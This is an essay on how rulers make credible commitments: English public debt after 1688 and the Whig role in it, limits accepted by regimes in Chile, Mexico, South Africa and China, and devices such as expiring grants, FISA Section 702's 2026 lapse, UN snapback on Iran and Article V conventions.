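Cox is right not to dismiss interest rates altogether, because if low rates counted as evidence of trust and high ones were ignored, the theory would be very hard to refute. The rationing argument implies that lending should have risen sharply, and it did. But lending could also have risen because the government had become richer. Annual tax receipts averaged about £1.5 million between 1665 and 1685 and had tripled by 1700. At 6%, the interest on £29.6 million would have been nearly £1.8 million a year, more than Charles II's average tax receipts, so he could not have paid it even if he had been perfectly honest.

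In England, a king's ability to pay was hard to separate from his willingness, because he had to ask Parliament for more tax revenue. Castile's kings, by contrast, owned silver and gold mines in the New World and could raise some taxes without anyone's consent. Castile's long-term debt grew from 5 million ducats in 1515 to 83 million in 1600, while royal revenue grew about fifteenfold. A ruler with that much control over revenue could borrow long-term without giving a parliament a veto over the debt. The exchange William made was attractive partly because English kings had failed to win the same control.

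Cox also disputes North and Weingast's claim that Parliament gained a veto over default. He thinks such a veto is logically impossible when the tax behind a loan brings in too little, as often happened, because lenders then go unpaid unless both the Crown and Parliament agree to a new tax. Lenders who want protection against such shortfalls therefore need people in power who will vote to tax themselves.

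### Why lenders needed the Whigs

Most members of both houses of Parliament owned land. Land taxes helped to service the debt, so the government could cut them if it defaulted. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, asks why a parliament of landowners would have protected lenders. He argues that extra veto points are neither necessary nor sufficient for credibility, which depends on who controls the veto points.

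Suppose, for illustration, that lenders' allies have a 50% chance of controlling any house of Parliament. With one house, they have the same chance of getting a new tax passed in a bad year. If there is a second house, and control of it is independent of control of the first, both must agree to the tax. The second veto cuts the chance to 25%, which makes lenders less safe.

Now suppose a bank owned by the lenders handles the government's money and can withhold it after a default. The government could take that power away only by passing a law through both houses, so lenders need allies in just one house to block it. The chance that they have allies in at least one is 75%. The Bank of England gave lenders this kind of protection, but only while their allies held enough power to protect the Bank.

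Those allies were the Whigs. Bankers and merchants held only about a seventh of the seats in the Commons, so they could not win votes alone. Whig landowners supported them on taxes and debt in return for support on religious toleration, the Protestant succession and war with France. Party leaders enforced the bargain by controlling access to political clubs and safe seats. In the votes for which records survive, more than 85% of members never voted across party lines. Between 1694 and 1715, 30 directors of the Bank were Whigs and 3 were Tories. A Whig majority in 1708–10 raised the land tax even though most Whigs were landowners.

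Interest rates on government borrowing were fairly low between 1701 and 1708, when the Whigs controlled only the House of Lords, and stayed low when they controlled both houses in 1708–09. In 1710 the Tories took over the ministry and then won the Commons by a landslide. Bank of England shares fell by 20% between July and early November, and the government had to pay more on its long-term loans. War does not easily explain this, because England had already been at war for eight years. Rates fell sharply after the Whigs returned in 1715, though peace must have helped.

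The Tory years also provide evidence against the idea that Parliament had stopped governments from changing the terms of their debts. In 1711 Parliament created the South Sea Company by converting short-term navy debts, which the government was struggling to pay, into company shares. The act did not force creditors to take the shares, but it gave them no other way to be repaid. Stasavage treats this as a unilateral renegotiation. The conversion also makes Cox's figure for 1715 somewhat weaker evidence, since some of the long-term debt included in it came from creditors who had little choice.

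Control of a veto point could also change quickly. In 1712, Queen Anne ended the Whig majority in the Lords by creating twelve Tory peers.

Stasavage estimated the effect of party control from 31 observations of interest rates between 1690 and 1730. Whig control of one house of Parliament was associated with a rate about 1.04 percentage points lower (standard error 0.30), which implies a rate about 2 points lower when the Whigs controlled both. The estimate controls for inflation, the amount borrowed, lottery loans and a downward trend of 0.1 points a year. The sample is small and includes no separate measure of war. The estimate also assumes that control of a second house lowers the rate as much as control of the first, whereas Stasavage's theory implies that the first should matter far more once the Bank of England exists.

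Stasavage (2007), in *Partisan politics and public debt*, used data on borrowing costs and Bank shares. He concluded that the constitutional changes may have started the revolution in public finance, but that it was consolidated only in 1715, when the Whigs gained unchecked control. The size of the Whig majority in the Commons explained credibility better than either a one-off change in 1715 or political stability regardless of party.

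That last comparison matters because investors had another reason to fear the Tories. Many people expected James II's exiled son to cancel all debts incurred since the revolution if he ever took the throne, and a Tory government made his return more likely. Fear of losing the settlement itself may therefore have caused part of the fall in 1710, which would support North and Weingast. Stasavage's later results make this less likely to be the whole explanation, but the two fears are hard to separate.

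France offers a hypothetical comparison. When Louis XIV died, several ministers suggested calling the Estates General, the national assembly, which had not met since 1614. One of them, the duc de Saint-Simon, wanted it to meet because he expected it to choose default. He thought its members would prefer bankruptcy to higher taxes, since most would come from the provinces, while most of the king's creditors were financiers in Paris. The Regent defaulted without calling it. Saint-Simon may have been wrong about how the members would vote, but he did not think an assembly would make the king's promises safer.

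### What each side has to concede

Defenders of North and Weingast have to give up the idea that the settlement quickly made property in general more secure, or that it set off rapid economic growth. Hodgson cites estimates that income per head grew by 0.74% a year from 1650 to 1700 and by 0.67% from 1700 to 1760. Growth clearly accelerated only after 1760. His hypothesis, which he says still needs detailed confirmation, is that the revolution contributed to growth by drawing England into long wars, which forced the government to reform its finances. Britain was at war with at least one major power in 45 of the 76 years from 1688 to 1763.

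The critics have to explain why long-term lending began in 1693 and not under Charles II, who was just as short of money. London already had people willing to lend, and several of the relevant legal principles were decades old. New financial methods from the Netherlands may have helped, but William knew of them when he arrived and still had no long-term public debt until he accepted Parliament's control over it. Hodgson, who rejects most of North and Weingast's argument about property, agrees that the accord between king and Parliament made the financial changes possible.

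Explanations that stress the Whig party also depend on the constitutional changes. Even well-organised Whigs could have done little for lenders in a parliament that Charles II could ignore. The changes gave Parliament control over money, and the Whigs then used that control in the lenders' favour.

In *What We Can Learn from the Early History of Sovereign Debt* (2015), Stasavage reviews seven centuries of European evidence and finds that states had the best access to credit when they gave creditors a privileged say in decisions and limited the influence of the taxpayers who had to repay them. He adds that such arrangements may sometimes have left society worse off. In England, the government's credit was at its best after 1715, when the Whigs faced the fewest checks, which is hard to reconcile with the view that checks and balances made the government trustworthy. Lenders could trust a strong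 Whig government because many of the people who would have lost from a default were Whigs themselves.

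## What ruling parties did after accepting limits in Chile, Mexico, South Africa and China

Rulers find it harder to keep a promise that may lose them office than a promise to repay a loan. Chile's military junta, Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), South Africa's National Party and the Chinese Communist Party all accepted limits that carried this risk in the 1980s and 1990s. To compare the four cases, it helps to ask what the rulers wanted or feared, what limit they accepted, who could enforce it, when it first hurt them, and what they did then.

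### Chile

The commanders who seized power in Chile in September 1973 promised to restore democracy eventually, but their leader, General Augusto Pinochet, said his government had goals and not deadlines. *How Judges Can Challenge Dictators and Get Away with It* (Verdugo 2021) recounts that an early draft of the constitution they adopted in 1980 made Pinochet president for sixteen years. Advisers warned that this would look like a broken promise, and the final text gave him eight years, followed by a plebiscite in 1988 in which voters would accept or reject the commanders' candidate for the next eight. Pinochet expected to win it, as he had won the tightly controlled plebiscite that approved the constitution.

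The constitution also created a seven-member Constitutional Tribunal, which had to approve certain important laws before they took effect. The regime controlled every appointment. Judges served renewable eight-year terms, so the regime could replace any judge who displeased it when their term ended. According to Verdugo, the junta wanted the Tribunal to approve its own laws and later to stop elected congresses from undoing them.

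The Tribunal first damaged the junta's interests in September 1985. The junta had drafted a law under which an electoral court would start work only at the first congressional elections, which would come after the plebiscite on Pinochet. No electoral court would therefore oversee the plebiscite. The draft followed the wording of a temporary clause in the constitution. *Seis sentencias relevantes del Tribunal Constitucional de Chile sobre derechos políticos* (Fernández González, 2022) explains that the judges weighed this clause against a permanent article that required a public electoral system. They ruled that a plebiscite without an electoral court could hardly be legitimate, so the court had to exist before the vote.

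Over the next three years the Tribunal struck down twelve provisions of a voter registration law, removed several restrictions on new parties, and pressed the junta to set the date of the plebiscite. The junta complied each time. It later declined to renew the term of the judge who had written the 1985 opinion, but it left his rulings in place.

Verdugo explains this obedience by comparing the harm a ruling would do to the regime with the harm of defying it. Defiance would have discredited the constitution, which held the regime's divided supporters together and would protect its policies and the armed forces once it left office. Pinochet also thought he would win despite the ruling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another term was worth 100 to him, that he put his chance of winning at 95% without supervision and 85% with it, and that he would lose 20 by splitting his supporters. Obeying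 the ruling then meant an expected loss of 10, less than the 20 he would lose by defying it, so he obeyed. Had he known that his chance in a supervised vote was only 40%, the expected loss from obeying would have been 55, and he would have had good reason to defy the judges.

Pinochet lost the plebiscite on 5 October 1988. The Tribunal Calificador de Elecciones, the electoral court that the 1985 ruling had brought forward, counted 3,967,579 votes against him (54.71%) and 3,119,110 for him (43.01%) in its *Sentencia Plebiscito 1988* (1988).

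Declassified American documents suggest that Pinochet did not intend to accept defeat. Kornbluh (2013), in *Oscars*, describes a plan that an informant revealed to the CIA. The government would delay the results, announce a false lead and call Pinochet's supporters into the streets, where clashes with the opposition would give the army a reason to step in. The government did stop its hourly announcements, but the police refused an order to lift their cordon against demonstrations in the capital. The United States had already warned the regime, privately and publicly, not to cancel the vote.

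At about one in the morning after the plebiscite, Pinochet met the junta. *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*, a report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, recounts that he asked the junta's members to sign a document giving him extraordinary powers and spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital. The air force commander, Fernando Matthei, refused, as did the army's representative and the heads of the police. The government had cut the junta members off from the official results that evening, so they had been following the opposition's count. To limit Pinochet's options, Matthei had told reporters on his way in that the No seemed to have won. The agency labelled the report as not finally evaluated, and several versions of that night reached the press.

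Barros, in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, traces the junta's independence to how the regime was organised. The army, navy and air force were separate services, and their commanders demanded rules for sharing power soon after the coup. They agreed to legislate only by unanimity, so Pinochet could not rewrite the law alone. When he tried to take over the junta's legislative powers, the navy and air force commanders stopped him, and the 1980 constitution was the compromise that ended the dispute. Barros worked largely from verbatim minutes of the junta's meetings, which a retired officer lent him. He concludes that a dictatorship can bind itself if several people share power within it. He also finds that before 1980 no institution restrained the commanders when they agreed, and the courts failed to protect people from their repression.

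Others see the regime as much closer to one-man rule. Valenzuela (1997), in *La Constitución de 1980 y el Inicio de la Redemocratización en Chile*, notes that unanimity also gave Pinochet a veto over legislation while he ran the executive. In 1978 Pinochet removed the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, who had opposed him. Verdugo thinks Barros probably goes too far in comparing the regime's internal checks to constitutionalism. But Leigh's replacement was Matthei, and although Pinochet could remove one commander at the height of his power, he needed several to back him on the night he lost a vote ten years later.

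The constitution still served Pinochet fairly well. Barros's *Military Dictatorship and Constitutionalism in Chile* (2002), a chapter of the same book, describes how he appeared on television the evening after the plebiscite, back in uniform, and told Chileans that they had decided only who should be president. The constitution kept him in that office until March 1990. It also provided for unelected senators and made military commanders hard to dismiss, and he remained head of the army until 1998. The insurance explanation therefore accounts for much of the regime's loyalty to its constitution. It does not explain why Pinochet gave way on the night of the plebiscite. He was ready to abandon the arrangement, but other military leaders would not let him.

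### Mexico

Mexico's PRI accepted limits when it was in more trouble than Pinochet had been in 1980. The party and its predecessors had held the presidency since 1929. In 1994 it faced an armed uprising in Chiapas, the assassination of its presidential candidate and, in December, a currency crisis. Ernesto Zedillo became president that month and immediately proposed remaking the Supreme Court. The reform removed the sitting justices, cut the court from 26 seats to 11 and required two-thirds of the Senate to approve each new justice. It also let a third of the members of either house of Congress challenge a federal law, but the court could strike the law down only if eight justices agreed.

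The PRI gave up little at first, because it had enough senators to approve justices without help and no single opposition party had the third of the deputies needed to bring a case. After losing the presidency in 2000, the PRI still had about two-fifths of the deputies and could bring cases itself, which is consistent with the limits serving as insurance against losing power.

Mexico's ruling party, the PRI, gave up more in 1996. Many Mexicans believed that it had stolen the 1988 presidential election, so it had reason to want an electoral authority whose results people would accept. The reform removed the interior minister from the council of the Federal Electoral Institute, which ran elections, and gave votes on the council only to nine members elected by two-thirds of the Chamber of Deputies. It also generally stopped a party's share of seats in the Chamber from exceeding its share of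 the vote by more than eight percentage points.

In July 1997 the PRI won 239 of the 500 seats in the Chamber of Deputies, losing its majority for the first time. In July 2000 its presidential candidate lost to Vicente Fox by about six points. President Zedillo acknowledged Fox's victory on television that night, which made it hard for anyone else in the party to dispute the result, and Fox took office in December. Defying the result would have meant taking on a respected electoral institute as well as the opposition. The PRI had helped to create the institute as an enforcer, and it was stronger in 2000 than in 1996.

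The court that the PRI built lasted until another party, Morena, became strong enough to replace it. Morena's founder, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, won the presidency in 2018. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down his changes to the electoral authority and blocked the transfer of the National Guard, a new police force, to the army. In February 2024 he proposed that voters elect all judges.

Morena and its allies won about 55% of the vote for the Chamber that June but received 364 of its 500 seats, because the authorities applied the eight-point cap to each party rather than to the coalition. The Chamber passed the judicial amendment by 359 votes to 135 on 4 September. The Senate passed it a week later by 86 to 41, exactly the two-thirds required, and an opposition senator supplied the last vote. In November, seven of the Supreme Court's eleven justices supported a challenge to the amendment,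 one fewer than the 1994 rule required.

Mexican voters chose a new nine-member Supreme Court and about half of the other federal judges on 1 June 2025. Turnout was roughly 13%. López Obrador had picked three of the nine winners for the old court, and all nine names had appeared on crib sheets that circulated before the vote. The new court took office on 1 September 2025, and the amendment scheduled the election of the remaining judges for 2027.

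This is partly a type shift problem, meaning that the people or aims behind a promise may change before it has to be kept. Morena had made no bargain over the court and did not expect to need its protection soon. But López Obrador had disliked the judges for years before he could replace them. The change in 2024 was that his coalition could now amend the constitution with almost no help from the opposition. Insurance explains why the PRI wanted a stronger court, while the sceptical explanation better accounts for how long the court lasted.

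### South Africa

South Africa's National Party had governed since 1948 and had built apartheid. By 1990 it faced sanctions, a weak economy and a revolt that it could contain but not end. That year President F. W. de Klerk legalised its main opponent, the African National Congress (ANC). The National Party hoped for a constitution that would guarantee the white minority a permanent share of power. In May 1992 talks stalled over the size of the majority needed to adopt a new constitution. South African History Online records that the ANC withdrew a compromise it had offered and decided to pressure the government with a campaign of mass action.

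Joe Slovo, chairman of the South African Communist Party and a senior figure in the ANC, suggested a compromise in *Negotiations* (1992), an article in the journal *African Communist*. Its most controversial proposal, quoted in Dixon's *Winning democracy in South Africa* (1992), was a "sunset" clause that would make the parties share power for a fixed number of years. Minority parties would sit in the government in proportion to their support but could not paralyse it. The state would also honour the contracts of existing civil servants, police and soldiers, or compensate them for retiring.

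Slovo thought the ANC would certainly win a free election. But mostly the same people would still run the army, police, civil service, courts and most of the economy, and they could do great damage to a new government. We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* adds that the ANC had no civil service of its own ready to take over. Slovo expected a temporary place in government and secure jobs to separate many of these people from the far right.

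Pallo Jordan, another ANC leader, objected that the movement was giving up confrontation for "a search for common ground". If it left the old security forces in place, he wrote, it would be "building its own funeral pyre". Slovo replied that the balance of forces favoured the ANC, but that nobody could promise it would be better in two years, and meanwhile most people were getting poorer. He ruled out permanent power-sharing. The ANC adopted the main points of his approach in November 1992.

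A time limit suited the bargain because the ANC was about to become much stronger. The National Party would have had little reason to believe a promise of permanent power-sharing, because the ANC could probably have undone it within a decade. A five-year promise covered the period when the old army and civil service could still have retaliated if the ANC had broken it.

South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 entitled any party with at least 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly to name a deputy president, and any party with at least 20 to a share of the cabinet. In April 1994 the ANC won 252 seats and the National Party won 82, just enough to make de Klerk a deputy president. His party accepted defeat and joined the government. It then failed to get power-sharing into the permanent constitution and left the government at the end of June 1996, almost three years before the arrangement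 would have expired.

The negotiators had also limited the incoming majority by agreeing on 34 principles that the permanent constitution had to respect and asking a new Constitutional Court to check that it did. An elected assembly adopted a text in May 1996. On 6 September the court refused to certify it because, among other things, it gave the provinces substantially less power than they had under the interim constitution, made the bill of rights too easy to amend and did too little to protect watchdogs such as the auditor-general from dismissal. The assembly passed a revised text on 11 October, and the court certified it on 4 December.

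By September 1996 the ANC was the dominant actor, so its compliance with the court's ruling matters more than the National Party's. Complying required little of the ANC, since the court had accepted most of the text. The ANC also held only 312 of the assembly's 490 seats, fifteen short of the two-thirds it needed to adopt a constitution alone. Defying the court would also have meant abandoning a settlement that had taken years to negotiate. The National Party got some of the insurance it wanted because, during the negotiations, it still controlled the army and the state and could give up that control in return.

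### China

China's term limit came from people who had lived through the rule of Mao Zedong, who led the Communist Party until his death in 1976. Many of the party's senior figures had suffered in the purges of his last decade. In a 1980 speech, his eventual successor, Deng Xiaoping, blamed the concentration of power and lifelong tenure in office. The constitution of December 1982 limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms.

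The people who wrote the limit hardly restricted their own power, even though the limit sounds like self-protection. It applied to the presidency, which was largely ceremonial. A Chinese leader's authority came from running the party and the military, and the constitution set no term limit for either position. Deng never served as president, and he chaired the party's military commission until 1989. He and other elders forced out two party leaders in the 1980s, regardless of their formal terms. They were mainly binding others, like the religious government that wrote Sunday closing into its constitution.

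No court could enforce the limit. The party controlled the National People's Congress, China's legislature, which could amend the constitution by a two-thirds vote. In practice the limit depended on senior leaders who each wanted a turn in office or a say over who came next. Jiang Zemin gave up the presidency on schedule in 2003 but kept his main military post until 2004. Hu Jintao gave up all three top positions in 2012 and 2013. An observer in 2013 could reasonably have thought the rule was getting stronger.

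Under the limit, Hu's successor, Xi Jinping, would have had to leave the presidency in 2023. He had spent his first term removing rivals in an anti-corruption campaign and taking personal charge of policy. On 11 March 2018 the Congress abolished the limit by 2,958 votes to 2, with three abstentions. In March 2023 it gave him a third term by 2,952 votes to none. The amendment had kept the two-term limit on the premier, and Li Keqiang stepped down from that post the same month.

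Xi could legally have stayed on as head of the party and the military without the amendment, so it added little to his formal powers. It probably mainly affected other officials, who could no longer expect a succession in 2023. Of the four cases, China supports the sceptics most clearly, because the limit disappeared once the leader it would have constrained no longer faced colleagues who could stop him.

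### Comparing the cases

| | Chile | Mexico | South Africa | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rulers wanted or feared | Lasting protection for their policies and the military | Believable election wins; protection in opposition | An end to the revolt without losing everything | Another Mao |
| Limit accepted | Plebiscite in 1988; Constitutional Tribunal | Stronger court (1994); independent electoral institute (1996) | Elections, with temporary power-sharing; binding principles | Two terms for the president (1982) |
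| Who could enforce it | Other commanders, police, divided supporters | Electoral institute, opposition parties | ANC and its supporters; the old state; a new court | Other senior party leaders |
| When it first hurt | 1985 ruling; 1988 defeat | 1997 | 1994; for the ANC, 1996 | 2003, mildly; 2018 for Xi |
| What they did then | Junta obeyed; Pinochet tried to annul the vote and failed | Accepted defeat; a later ruling party replaced the court | Accepted defeat; the ANC revised its text | Jiang and Hu left office; Xi had the limit abolished |
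| Explanation it favours | Insurance, then the sceptical view | Insurance, then the sceptical view | Exchange and insurance | Sceptical |

The rulers' motives differed, but in every case the outcome depended on who could still resist when the limit began to work against the rulers. Timing may matter too. The Chilean plebiscite came eight years after the constitution, and the PRI and the ANC faced their tests within four years of accepting limits. Many of the people who had bargained for those limits were still there to defend them. The Mexican court was almost thirty years old when Morena replaced it, and China's term limit was thirty-five when it was removed. A limit that first works against rulers decades later has to last through many more changes in who holds power, but four cases cannot establish a pattern, and some old limits elsewhere have held.

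Mistaken predictions also played a large part. Pinochet ignored polls that showed him losing, and Taiwan's Kuomintang overestimated how long it would keep winning elections. A ruler who forecasts well will accept fewer limits that could remove him, or will attack the institutions that enforce them sooner.

### The selection problem

People tend to remember limits that lasted long enough to matter, and to see a promise that a ruler broke within months as a tactic or a lie. A list of well-known limits will therefore make limits in general look more durable than they are.

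Chile's junta had a mixed record of keeping to its own rules. Its presidency was originally meant to rotate among the commanders every year, but Valenzuela describes how Pinochet secured sole control of the executive in June 1974, nine months after the coup. The junta also nominally kept the constitution of 1925, but in December 1973 it decreed that any junta law that conflicted with the constitution would automatically amend it. The same officers later obeyed the Constitutional Tribunal, so a study of the Tribunal alone would overstate how consistently the junta kept to its rules.

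The bias can be large. Suppose that rulers adopt 100 limits, that 70 of them collapse within two years and are soon forgotten, and that 15 of the other 30 hold when they first work against the ruler's interests. Someone who studied only the remembered cases would conclude that half of all limits hold, when only 15% do. The remembered cases can also understate how often limits hold, because a limit that deters a ruler from even trying to break it leaves no crisis for historians to write about.

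Including failures such as China's helps only a little, because China's limit lasted for decades before it failed. Verdugo's comparisons add some limits that failed sooner. In Venezuela, the Supreme Court supported Hugo Chávez's plan for an assembly to write a new constitution and then failed to restrain the assembly. In Bolivia, Evo Morales's government introduced a constitution with presidential term limits in 2009, and a court later removed them so that he could keep running. A fairer test would be to list each limit in some group of countries on the day rulers accepted it, then follow all of them, including those that nobody now thinks of as limits.

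## How expiry dates and amendment routes can bind whoever holds power

Chile's junta would have had to cancel a vote or defy a court to escape its own constitution. When a law has an expiry date, the ruler has to act to keep it, and his opponents can let it lapse by doing nothing. The date binds him if he would be worse off without the law and cannot renew it alone. It doesn't bind a king who would welcome the end of a ban on royal monopolies, and it does little to constrain a dictator whose own appointees vote on renewals.

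An unblockable amendment route is a procedure for changing the rules without the dominant actor's consent. It helps opponents who want a new rule, not just the end of an old one.

### Taxes granted for six months at a time

Charles II and James II had both received the customs revenue for life, but when William III came to the throne, Parliament granted it to him for six months, then for another six, and then for terms of one, four and five years. He always faced a date when he would lose over a fifth of his income unless he made a new deal. Cox treats these time limits as one of the crucial changes of the period. Parliament had sometimes set such limits before, but the Bill of Rights was the first statute to make it illegal to levy a tax for longer than Parliament had granted it.

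Cox measures the threat as a share of the monarch's annual income:

T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ / (P + T)

Parliament could end about £2.21 million of William and Mary's yearly income, but not the other £0.69 million. If the monarchs discounted the future at 10% a year and Parliament could end the income in one year, its threat to do so was worth 69% of their total income. The same threat was worth only 7% of James II's income, because Parliament had put time limits on just a few of his duties, such as those on wine, tobacco and linen, and those ran for five or eight years.

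The 69% figure is probably too low. In their first two years William and Mary had almost no permanent income, and the first customs grants lasted six months, not a year. The formula also counts only one year of lost revenue, however long the loss might last. It is therefore better for comparing monarchs than for estimating what either would have paid to avoid a lapse.

The same T and P give a sense of how much the length of the grants mattered.

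| Length of grant | Share of income threatened, r = 10% | Share of income threatened, r = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 73% | 67% |
| One year | 69% | 59% |
| Eight years | 36% | 9% |

Even with eight-year grants, William would have faced a threat five times as large as James did. Had Parliament granted James's limited duties for a single year, the threat to him would have risen only to between 10 and 14%. So the difference between the two reigns came mostly from how much money had a time limit, and less from how short the limit was. Short terms matter more when a ruler cares little about the future, as in a desperate war. At a discount rate of 30%, the eight-year threat nearly disappears, while the one-year threat is still worth more than half his income.

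Parliament also set an expiry date on the power to discipline the army. The Mutiny Act of 1689, which authorised courts martial for mutiny and desertion, lasted about seven months, so the Crown had to keep seeking renewals. Cox points out that this act and the Bill of Rights also made it illegal to keep a standing army without Parliament's assent. A king who planned to crush Parliament would have had to break the law early on, giving his opponents time to organise. But the army did not automatically disband when the act lapsed. Parliament let the act expire in 1698, after the war with France, and a smaller army continued to serve during the several years without one.

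### Why Parliament seldom had to refuse

Letting a law lapse can hurt the people who refuse to renew it. If Parliament had cut off William's money while his troops were in the field, it might have lost a war that most of its members wanted to win. William knew this, so the threat was weaker than one would infer from the 69% figure.

Cox argues that Parliament got around the problem by asking for less. It could threaten to withhold money until the king dismissed ministers it disliked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the king would lose 20 from a lapse and sees a one-in-ten chance that Parliament will carry out the threat. His expected loss is 2, so he will give up a minister who is worth 1 to him, but not control of the war, which is worth 10. In 1697 the Earl of Sunderland, who had managed Parliament for the king, had to resign.

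The deadlines also helped William. Parliament had to trust him only until the next one, so it was more willing to vote taxes, and receipts more than doubled by 1695. Cox thinks Parliament's spending conditions and audits would have been wasted effort without a regular chance to punish misuse. But legislators may not want to use the chance to refuse that a renewal date gives them. Parliament audited much less after 1714, once the Whigs dominated both the ministry and Parliament, which Cox sees as normal under one-party rule.

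### A deadline that Congress usually met

For most of its history, Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had an expiry date of this weaker kind. The section allowed intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Congress enacted it in 2008 with an expiry date and set a new one at each renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Supporters warned for years that a lapse would expose the country to terrorist attacks, so legislators had as much reason to fear the deadline as the agencies did.

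The renewals still gave critics a chance to win limits, because Congress generally changed the law when it renewed it. In 2024 it closed the last exceptions to a ban on collecting messages that merely mention a target, and it wrote the FBI's internal rules for approving searches of Americans' data into law. But the same act widened the programme to cover drug trafficking and more kinds of company, which shows that a deadline also gives people who want to expand a power a chance to do so.

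The 2024 act set Section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026. That month, Republican leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal or the 18-month one that President Trump had demanded (Michigan Public, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). Congress extended the law to 30 April, and then to 12 June by a House vote of 261 to 111 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 218 votes to 198. Section 702 lapsed the next day, for the first time according to DiMolfetta's *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (2026).

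Some members voted no because the FBI could search Americans' messages without a warrant. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) also attributes the result to Democratic leaders' refusal to negotiate until Trump reversed his choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, as acting director of national intelligence. The parliaments of the 1690s would have understood that reason. Hours after the vote, Trump said he would nominate someone else to the permanent post. The vote may have prompted this, though Pulte still briefly served as acting director.

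The lapse did not stop the collection. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing orders in force until they expire. In March, a month before the original expiry date, the government reportedly obtained the surveillance court's approval for another year of collection, in effect extending its own deadline to 17 March 2027. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said nobody had tested in court the theory that collection could continue after the lapse. But in 2008 the surveillance court had upheld a similar clause in an earlier surveillance law.

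The government stands to lose a lot if the programme lapses. NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) reports the government's claim that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme. Without it, agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

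The government may have ways around Congress. In June, two Republican committee chairs urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. If such an order could replace most of what the law allowed, the president could renew the power without Congress, and the expiry date would hardly bind him.

By late November, Congress had still not restored Section 702. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress arrived. Some supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. Guariglia (2026), in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, opposed this on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The tactic makes renewal harder to refuse, because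 a member who wants Section 702 to stay lapsed would have to vote against the whole defence bill.

### Turning a veto around

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 addressed a different obstacle to enforcement. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from United Nations sanctions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia and China, as permanent members of the Security Council, could have vetoed any resolution to do so.

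The negotiators solved this by changing the reversion point, through a procedure diplomats called snapback. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, a country that was party to the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another party. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it adopted nothing, the old sanctions returned. A veto could therefore block only the relief, so Russia and China had given up in advance their power to protect Iran from the old sanctions.

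Snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, depended on agreement about who could start it. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and tried to use snapback in August 2020, arguing that the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed. The Council took no action, and most governments carried on as if the sanctions had not returned.

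Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal, so they had a much better claim to trigger snapback. Iran had been exceeding the limits since 2019, but they held back for years, probably in part because snapback would have destroyed an agreement they hoped to save. Parliament had faced a similar problem with William's war. The procedure was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and the three governments triggered it on 28 August. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief got only four of the nine votes it needed in the Council, so nobody had to use a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also got four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, New York time.

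Russia and China refused to recognise this. They argued that the notification was invalid because the Europeans had broken their own commitments and skipped the deal's dispute procedure. In October they joined Iran in telling the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule and that the sanctions question had ended with it. The European Union and Britain, meanwhile, reimposed their own sanctions. Snapback worked as intended inside the Council, where neither Russia nor China could stop the countdown. But the old resolutions banned most major arms sales to Iran, and snapback could not make Russia and China, among the countries best placed to sell those arms, enforce a ban they said was not in force.

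### Amendments that Congress cannot block

The framers of the US Constitution worried about similar obstruction. A draft from early September 1787 left Congress in control of proposing amendments. George Mason objected that if the government became oppressive, the people would never get needed amendments. The delegates therefore added a second route to Article V. If two-thirds of the state legislatures apply, Congress must call a convention to propose amendments, which take effect once three-quarters of the states ratify them. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist* that the wording was "peremptory" and left Congress no discretion.

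The states have never used the convention route, and Congress proposed all 27 amendments. With fifty states, calling a convention now requires 34 applications, and ratifying any amendment requires 38 states. That is easier than the unanimity that let Rhode Island block an import duty under the Articles of Confederation, but still very hard. The route also relies on Congress more than Hamilton suggested, because Congress receives and counts the applications, and somebody has to decide whether those on different subjects count together and whether old ones are still valid. Madison warned in 1787 of difficulties over a convention's form and quorum, and the Constitution still specifies neither. It is also unclear whether any court would order Congress to act.

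An amendment route can influence the people it bypasses even when it is never used. State legislatures originally chose US senators, and the Senate resisted proposals for voters to elect them directly. By the early 1910s, close to two-thirds of the states had asked for a convention on the subject. In 1912 Congress proposed the Seventeenth Amendment, which introduced direct elections. Senators may have preferred an amendment they had drafted to a convention they could not control. But many of them already owed their seats to popular votes that state legislatures had agreed to follow, so the threat of a convention is only part of the explanation.

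The constitutions of fourteen states require a vote every ten, sixteen or twenty years on whether to hold a constitutional convention, even if the legislature doesn't want one. These votes are most useful for reforms that legislators have a personal reason to block, such as term limits or new rules for drawing their districts.

Voters nearly always reject a convention. Rhode Island voters approved one in 1984, but for the next forty years every automatic question in every state failed. In New York in 2017, 83% of those who answered the question voted against a convention. Many people fear that a convention could reopen parts of the constitution they like, and public-sector unions in New York campaigned against one to protect their members' pensions. The vote therefore binds legislators only loosely, because they can usually expect the proposal to fail.

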